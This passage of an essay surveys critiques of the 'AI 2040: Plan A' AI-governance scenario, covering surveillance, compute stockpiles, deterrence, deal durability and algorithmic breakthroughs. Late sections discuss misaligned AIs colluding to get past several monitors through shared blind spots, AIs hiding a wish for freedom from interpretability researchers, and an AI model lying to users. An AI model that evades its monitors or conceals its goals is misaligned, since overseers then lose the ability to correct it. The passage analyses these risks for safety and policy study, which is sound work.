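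These comparisons are a good answer to the word "totalitarian" but a weaker one to Naam's main point. A person can dislike tax reporting, the war on drugs and Plan A, and existing government intrusions on privacy are no reason to add another. In several of Mowshowitz's examples, restrictions also outlast the reasons for them, as a critic of Plan A would predict.

### Who could read the conversations?

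Alexander is mostly right about chips, but what governments could learn about the people using them is a harder question. The most detailed criticism on this point is *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a LessWrong post by someone who takes advanced AI seriously. It argues that the plan would make it technically trivial for a government to read nearly everything people do with AI, because almost all of it would run in data centres with taps on their optical cables. Without new open-weight models, people who wanted an advanced AI would have no alternative to these data centres.

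The plan's promise of privacy is also narrower than Alexander's post suggests. The critique reports these worldwide caps from one of the supplements:

| Level of privacy | Maximum computing power, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Full zero data retention | 100,000 |
| "Probabilistic" zero data retention | 100 million |
| No zero data retention | 100 billion |

The world would have about 280 million H100-equivalents when the deal began, so the fully private share would be about 1 part in 2,800. In 2034, with 60 billion, it would be 1 part in 600,000. Even the "probabilistic" tier, in which operators would presumably keep a random sample of conversations, would cover only about 1 part in 600 by then. Consumers might still do most of their chatting in private, since older models need less computing power, but a business could not privately plan its strategy with the best available AI.

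The critic also objects that nothing enforces these promises. If one country leaves the deal, the other can destroy its chips, but there is no similar penalty for a government that starts reading its citizens' conversations. The critic concludes that the authors hope privacy will be protected but have no plan to protect it.

Better technology might help. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a system in which the company keeps the original data and gives inspectors only signed hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data. The hashes reveal nothing readable, but they would no longer match if anyone later altered the data. Inspectors can then demand that the company put a random selection of the data into a secure environment, which gives them only an answer in an agreed format. This could keep Chinese inspectors from reading Americans' conversations, but the American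 government might still order an American company to hand over the originals.

Finding dangerous uses of AI is harder than checking which programs a data centre runs. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay written before Plan A by a US government adviser on chip export controls, says there is no known way to identify or stop only the excessively risky uses while preserving nearly everyone else's privacy. The adviser spent many months looking for one. The essay does not reject all chip controls, but it suggests that Plan A cannot count on an invention to remove the conflict between safety and privacy.

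### Compared with what?

Mowshowitz complained that Naam was comparing Plan A with a future in which companies build AI at full speed, governments hardly restrict it, and "nothing goes seriously wrong". Mowshowitz does not think that future is available. He asked whether, even leaving superintelligence aside, people would prefer the restrictions in Plan A or the ones that would follow if unrestricted AI led to a pandemic like Covid. He also said that critics list the values they want to preserve, such as competition and privacy, without explaining how those would survive the kind of AI the scenario describes.

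This part of the argument is about forecasts. He is right about the comparison if dangerous AI is coming. But Naam called the threat "made up" and doubts an intelligence explosion because of diminishing returns, so for him the obvious comparison is an uneventful future.

*AI 2040: Plan A* compares its deal with a race that ends badly for liberty even if companies align their AIs. In that race, a tiny group, or even one person, would control the world's only superintelligences for some months, and some of the options those AIs offered would amount to taking over the world. Alexander says the authors predict that under Plan A there would be about ten companies in 2035, in three to six countries, each with at least a quarter of the leader's computing power.

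### Buterin on kinds of pause

Vitalik Buterin thought people paid too little attention to the differences between "pause buttons", some of which concentrate power far more than others. In the arrangement he fears most, one to five actors can cut off people they consider bad while exempting themselves. Under mutually assured compute destruction, by contrast, any one of two to five actors could start a "global compute winter", in which everyone loses.

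For example, a government that could switch off a rival's data centres and leave its own running would gain an advantage every time it did so. It could also use the threat to win disputes unrelated to AI. Under mutual destruction, it would lose its own chips too, so it would have a reason to act only in an emergency, though Buterin added the condition "if they work".

He also praised the plan for requiring openness, which makes it harder for anyone to monopolise advanced AI. Krier thought it misleading to present the plan as friendly to open source when it bans open weights. The AI Futures Project answered that an AI's training code and data are more useful than its weights for finding out whether it is secretly working for somebody else. One reader who preferred the weights pointed out that researchers already have several techniques for examining them. The group then admitted that its argument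 was somewhat misleading, because the public would not see most of the training data.

Buterin's point about mutual destruction works better between countries than within one. China could retaliate if America switched off Chinese data centres, but nobody could retaliate comparably if an American president switched off a company that had annoyed him. Within a country, the plan relies on the evidence behind a regulator's decision being public, and on courts and Congress being willing to use that evidence.

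### If superintelligence is near

Mowshowitz thinks that objections about government power become much harder to defend once a critic accepts that superintelligence is possible. The critic can then no longer assume the uneventful future Naam describes, and the trial and error Krier proposes would have only months to work. Krier says his view does not depend on how capable AI becomes, because he doubts that it will arrive as a single entity with drives of its own. If he is right, people would have less need to guard against an AI takeover but would still have to worry about who owned the AIs.

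The objection to surveillance gets stronger if people run their businesses and election campaigns with AI, because a government that can read what goes through the data centres can then learn almost everything about its opponents. One sceptic of Plan A wrote beneath the reply to Krier that believing in superintelligence was central to some of their concerns.

Governments might also adopt the controls and leave out the protections. Alexander admits that a "less-idealistic government" could ban open weights without making companies publish their research. A commenter on the critique of the deal argued that every plan has a version that gives more power to whoever carries it out, and asked why China would choose Plan A over Plan A without the privacy. The AI Futures Project replied that the same danger exists under every plan except perhaps a total shutdown, and that surveillance would be worse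 in a race because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI. That is a fair defence of Plan A against Plans B, C and D, but for people who put liberty first it is also an argument for Plan S.

In the same reply, the group said that Plan A "would still work OK" without the ban on open weights and with a much larger share of private use. With those changes, the dangers of open weights would return and safety researchers would have fewer records of how AIs behave. But the changes would address two of the most specific complaints about liberty while keeping the count of the world's chips.

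Some policies do not require settling the argument first. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published on the economics blog Noahpinion, favours measures that are cheap or useful even if the danger never appears, and avoids creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. Its recommendations include faster work on verification technology, which Plan A needs. Engineers building it now could also decide whether inspectors will receive a hash or a readable conversation, a choice that will be harder to change once the devices are in every data centre.

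## Would the slowdown make superintelligence safer?

Some critics accept that superintelligence may be close and would tolerate heavy controls on chips, but doubt that Plan A would make it safer. The commenter Topynate argued that the plan makes sense only if alignment is too hard to solve during a race, yet easy enough to solve before the deal falls apart, and Mowshowitz agreed in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*. People who think alignment is harder than that tend to prefer Plan S, the total halt, while those who think it is easier see no need for a deal.

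### Davidson's dry tinder

Tom Davidson, who gave feedback on a draft of the plan, worries about what would happen if the deal collapsed. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he compares Plan A to a city whose citizens stop a fire outside the gates, then fill the city with huge structures for studying the fire, all made of dry tinder. The tinder represents the stock of chips, which keeps growing while the deal holds back software.

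Davidson uses an estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The scenario's figures imply 280 million H100-equivalents around the time of the deal and 60 billion in 2034. That is about 214 times as many, or 10 to the power 2.33, so the explosion would be about 43 times faster (5 to the power 2.33). An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about nine days if the deal collapsed in 2034. Davidson expects 10,000 times as many chips in 2040 as in 2030, which he calculates would make the explosion about 600 times faster.

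The result depends heavily on the number five. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, which uses the AI Futures Project's own model, gives a median of about six and an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8.

| Effect of ten times more compute | Speed-up by 2034 | A one-year explosion would take |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times faster | 19 times | 20 days |
| 5 times faster | 43 times | 9 days |
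| 6 times faster | 65 times | 6 days |
| 8 times faster | 127 times | 3 days |

That analysis estimates how much a company would slow down if it lost nine tenths of its research compute. The company could run fewer experiments and would need better software to reach each level of capability, and good ideas get harder to find as researchers use them up. The slowdown is less than tenfold because research effort falls by less than compute does. But the analysis models only a tenfold cut and assumes that compute affects research effort in the same way throughout that range. Davidson applies the result to a much larger change in the other direction, so his figure for 2040 is especially uncertain.

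A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some work takes time no matter how many chips a company has. An explosion 600 times faster would squeeze a year of progress into about 15 hours, too little time for an experiment that takes a week. The objection is good against the most extreme figures, but Davidson's argument does not depend on them, because governments would struggle to respond in two months, let alone nine days.

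Algorithms as well as chips could fuel an intelligence explosion. Companies under Plan A would publish new algorithms, and the Consortium would ban the dangerous ones. A government that broke the deal could therefore use years of banned techniques almost at once. More companies and countries would also have the chips and software to start an intelligence explosion than when the deal began.

Davidson says the importance of this depends on how dangerous the future would have been without the plan. If an intelligence explosion was 99 percent likely to cause extinction, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, Plan A could create the danger it was meant to prevent. Lifland's estimates imply a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover in a race, so a collapse could add at most 25 percentage points,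 compared with up to 90 for someone who starts at 10 percent.

### Would a government carry out the threat?

Plan A protects against all this through mutually assured compute destruction, which lets each government destroy the other's chips if the deal breaks down. Davidson doubts that either government would act in time. If inspectors took several days to notice a secret intelligence explosion, it might already be over, or the cheating government might have copied its models and methods to a safe place. That government could also use millions of expert-level AIs to look for gaps in the monitoring, so Davidson wants AI companies everywhere to make their models refuse such work.

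He worries most that a government able to destroy the chips would choose not to. The fear of retaliation that discourages attacks in a nuclear standoff would, under Plan A, discourage each side from punishing a cheat. If America broke the deal, China could destroy American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own. It would also fall further behind, because the surviving chips would be the ones each country had kept in storage, 80 percent of them American and 8 percent Chinese. China's compute would drop from roughly half of America's to a tenth.

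The losses would go far beyond data centres. A country that kept its chip factories and robots could soon rebuild, so those would have to be destroyed too, and by then they would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, even though those controls were a tiny sacrifice by comparison. He suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would solve the problem of a president hesitating, but it would give AIs control over an act of war years before the plan gives them any other authority, and one false alarm could ruin both economies.

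Davidson also worries that China would be in a much stronger position after a collapse than it is today, because it would have the published algorithms and, if nobody destroyed the chips, nearly as much compute as America. He thinks a Chinese victory would probably lead to a global dictatorship. But he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of AI takeover by much more than it increases this risk, and he is sympathetic to the plan overall.

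Davidson leans towards doing the reverse of Plan A at first, by freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly. This has two serious drawbacks. Big models can reason in text that people can read, while smaller and cleverer ones are more likely to use neuralese. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but a government that freezes chips first can build more data centres later if it changes its mind, whereas reversing a chip build-up would mean persuading people to destroy enormously valuable property.

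The authors partly agree with Davidson's criticism. The day after the release, Larsen cited it and suggested writing a version of Plan A that limits compute instead of algorithms, which he thought would also be easier to enforce. The scenario's preference for bigger computers over better algorithms depends on the threat to destroy the chips, and Davidson doubts that threat.

### Soares and the exit to Plan S

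Nate Soares of MIRI expects trouble even if the deal holds, because he thinks people working with AIs on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. He suspects that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and he expects people to push ahead rather than accept that.

Suppose expert-level AIs produce 1,000 alignment proposals, of which ten would work. If human reviewers approve all ten but also 5 percent of the others, they approve about 60 proposals, and about five out of six of those would fail. More years and more AIs would produce more proposals, but this would help only if the reviewers also became better at spotting mistakes. Plan A tries to improve the reviewing by letting rival companies and outsiders examine the research, and the scenario includes a branch in which regulators approve a flawed safety case.

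Even so, Soares thinks attempting Plan A might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he says "has a shot". He does not consider Plan A "completely fatal" because he can imagine an especially competent and lucky humanity heeding the warning signs.

Davidson's argument is a problem for this route. If leaders saw the warning signs in 2036, they would have to shut down or guard more than 200 times as many chips as existed when the deal began, in an economy that had come to depend on them. Anyone who supports Plan A mainly as a way to reach Plan S therefore has a good reason to prefer a version with fewer chips.

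### How long would a deal hold?

AI 2040: Plan A's main reply to supporters of Plan S is that a shutdown would be unstable because it would bring no progress and no dividend to share. Raymond Arnold argued that the choice among versions of Plans A and S depends heavily on how long such a deal would hold.

The AI Futures Project estimates that its own deal has about a 50 percent chance of dissolving or badly degrading before 2040. If the risk were constant, it would be 6 or 7 percent a year, and a deal would have only about a one in five chance of lasting the 25 years that some supporters of Plan S want.

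But the risk may fall over time. In the launch discussion hosted by the AI Futures Project, one reader expected hidden chips to become scarcer during a long halt, because chips would wear out and people who knew about them would talk. In a passage that Bayesian Investor quotes, the scenario similarly claims that agreements under Plan A become more stable once lie detectors work, because cheating is so hard. Both a halt and Plan A might therefore be most fragile in their first few years.

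Another reader proposed destroying much of the world's stock of AI chips, the chip factories and the advanced lithography machines, and dispersing the teams that know how to build them. This reader thought it would then take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train leading AIs again, which would leave time to revive the deal if it collapsed. Some evidence supports the lower figure. China has been trying to build its own advanced lithography machine since about 2019, and its government aims to make working chips with one by 2028.

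The AI Futures Project replied that this was "plausibly as good or better than Plan A". Its main concern was secret projects. A project with 100,000 hidden chips would matter little in Plan A, where everyone else has far more, but it could give a country a real advantage in a world without advanced chips. By 2040 the project might be a few years from automating AI research while diplomats were still arguing about how to restart.

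The reader answered that spies would probably find such a project, and that its chips would fail after about five years and could not be replaced. A superintelligence would also have fewer robots and data centres to seize than in Plan A, so it would have to build its own, and other countries would notice. The proposal therefore looks at least as safe as Plan A against secret projects. It would be harder politically, since governments would be destroying an industry outright.

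A halt that left chip factories running would be much worse. One reader warned that if chip production and research continued for decades under Plan S, the eventual takeoff could be so fast that the halt did more harm than good. Davidson's tinder is therefore a problem for any plan that restrains AI but not hardware, including some versions of a shutdown.

Supporters of a long halt also have to say what people would do with the time. The reader who wanted to dismantle the factories thought the world might simply become better at handling AI, and hoped that America and China could be as friendly in 2126 as France and Germany are now. Others hoped to make people more intelligent, for example by genetic engineering, so that they could solve alignment themselves. One author doubted that this would help as much as its supporters expected, because cleverer people might race to superintelligence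 too. He thought it would take at least 40 years to raise the whole population's intelligence substantially. A halt would then have to last much longer than any deal the group considers likely.

### Could better ideas replace the chips?

Controls on data centres would achieve little if someone discovered how to build superintelligence without one. A LessWrong reader argued that researchers will probably find and publish a far more efficient learning algorithm that could run on modest hardware. The reader wanted governments to restrict the publication of AI research, and complained that Plan A requires publication instead.

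Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, partly by making companies publish their discoveries, which gives them less reason to look for new ones. The reader answered that researchers have often given their best ideas away. Google, for example, published the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design OpenAI and Anthropic built their models on. According to another commenter, Romeo Dean conceded on a podcast that transparency alone would not slow algorithmic progress enough, and that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

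Secrecy also has a weakness, because if American and Chinese officials supervised the same secret research, both governments would learn about any efficient algorithm. Either could then run it without telling the other. The reader accepted that this would still be very bad, but mainly wanted the delay.

The size of the danger depends on how much of AI progress needs large computers. A reader who sided with the authors estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress does. In the LessWrong discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team added that radically better designs that need much less compute seem to be rare, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success.

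The AI Futures Project also expects secret projects to be slow because they would have little compute. One reader could not understand why a secret project would need more than ten years to do what racing companies do in about one. The AI Futures Project replied that the secret project would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world had about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research. In the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, it estimated that such a project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the deal. If ten times less compute makes takeoff six times slower, 30 times less makes it about 14 times slower. But an algorithm that needed 30 times less compute could remove most of that delay, and under Plan A anyone could read about such an algorithm.

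A breakthrough would be even more dangerous in the legal data centres. One commenter defended Plan A against the modest-hardware objection, then withdrew the defence after realising that the plan holds back algorithms while chips accumulate, so a simple discovery could make a far larger difference than in a world with fewer chips. A similar conclusion came from a commenter on Davidson's essay, who thought that today's models learn new skills too slowly to set off an intelligence explosion, but that the money they attract pays for chips that someone with a better idea could use.

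The most practical suggestion came from a reader who wanted Plan A's main tripwire to be the amount of hardware needed to match last year's best model. Regulators could measure this regularly, and if it fell too quickly, they would know that chip controls were becoming less effective.

### Millions of experts for years

Mitchell Porter doubted that the long middle of the scenario could happen. He wrote that the world could not have many millions of AIs at the level of top human experts without producing superintelligence long before 2040, and that he would expect it within a few years.

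The team considered who would produce superintelligence. It argued that companies with legal chips would work under close regulation and in public view. A secret project would have far fewer chips, and could hardly use the legal expert-level AIs for its research without the monitors noticing. Porter answered that people would lose control whatever the rules were. "A million digital von Neumanns is an apocalyptic event", he wrote, referring to the mathematician John von Neumann.

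Another commenter tried to work out how the AIs would escape. An AI trying to build its successor illegally would need to get past monitors from several other companies, and no single trick is likely to fool them all. But if every AI in the data centre were misaligned, they might cooperate with one another.

Much therefore depends on whether the monitors fail independently. Suppose there are five, and each misses one escape attempt in ten. All five will miss the same attempt only once in 100,000 times if their mistakes are unrelated, but one time in ten if they share the same blind spot. Plan A may make shared blind spots more likely, because companies that can read one another's research will probably train their AIs in similar ways. Porter has not shown that escape is inevitable, but having many monitors provides little assurance without evidence that their blind spots differ.

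### Wittle and AIs as partners

John Wittle complained that people in the scenario treat AIs as adversaries to the end. He thought force could not produce mutual cooperation, because programming cooperation into another mind is itself a hostile act. He also thought that giving AIs some real standing would be simple and require little sacrifice, and that people would not even have to give up control.

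A reader on LessWrong asked why the plan offered misaligned AIs deals for cooperating but did not reward aligned ones. One answer was that an aligned AI already wants what people want. Another reader pointed out that rewarding only misaligned AIs could create bad incentives while both AIs and people held power. An AI that shared only some human values ought to benefit from moving closer to them, but it might do better by staying misaligned and bargaining. The AI Futures Project agreed that people should reward aligned AIs too, and said how to do so needed more research.

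The first reader still worried that developers might define an aligned AI as one that does not want freedoms of its own. An AI that did want them would then have a reason to hide it, perhaps so well that researchers examining its internal workings could not find it. The slowdown could make this worse if AIs spent those years learning which answers keep them out of trouble.

McCluskey questioned whether an AI in 2035 would have enough continuity for its promises to mean anything. A company might replace a model before it could keep its promise. Wittle's proposal has the same problem, since partners have to last long enough to trust each other. But the proposal is compatible with a slowdown, and people can keep promises to AIs without settling whether AIs deserve standing.

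### Tabarrok on what markets reward

Maxwell Tabarrok, who had dismissed the plan as "pause and let us figure out what to do", thinks research on alignment and control is already going fairly well without a slowdown. He wrote that they are "very useful properties for products to have", and that both have improved along with AI's capabilities. He therefore expects companies to keep working on them. He would want an extremely clear account of both the risks and the solutions before governments gave new institutions so much power.

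Two weeks before Plan A came out, he had argued more generally that something nobody will pay for probably does not matter much. He admitted exceptions, including externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Mowshowitz thought the exceptions were the important part. He argued that anyone who can explain why the market does not pay for something valuable has found an opportunity to do good.

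AI companies plausibly have too little incentive to delay for safety, because their shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth. Suppose a delay would cost a $1 trillion company $10 billion and reduce the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. The delay would be worth $100 billion to the world but only $1 billion to the shareholders, so they would refuse it.

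Tabarrok is right that companies have an incentive to fix the faults customers notice, because a coding agent that ignores instructions loses business. Even that incentive is limited, since users put up with lies from OpenAI's o3. Customers also can't test how a system would behave once nobody could correct it, which is the main question Plan A's extra years are meant to answer.

Mowshowitz also rejected Tabarrok's claim that events had destroyed the credibility of slowing down, pointing to the slowdowns that had just followed Anthropic's Mythos. Those slowdowns show that slowing down is politically possible, but not that it makes AI easier to align.

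### Kokotajlo's own doubt

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even a decade probably would not be enough for people to solve alignment on their own. Plan A therefore depends on expert-level AIs that are honest enough to help.

Lie detectors would help, but the AI Futures Project sees only about a two in three chance that they would work as described if AI stays at the level of top experts. Its estimate rises to 95 percent with superintelligence, but detectors that arrive then would be too late to help anyone decide whether to build it. The group also told a reader that AIs may not become good at philosophy by default, though people would need their help with questions such as what counts as suffering. It called this "a big concern" and said it wished it had thought about it more carefully.

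Kokotajlo would extend the halt if alignment were still unsolved in 2040, but his group thinks the deal has only about an even chance of still being in good condition by then.
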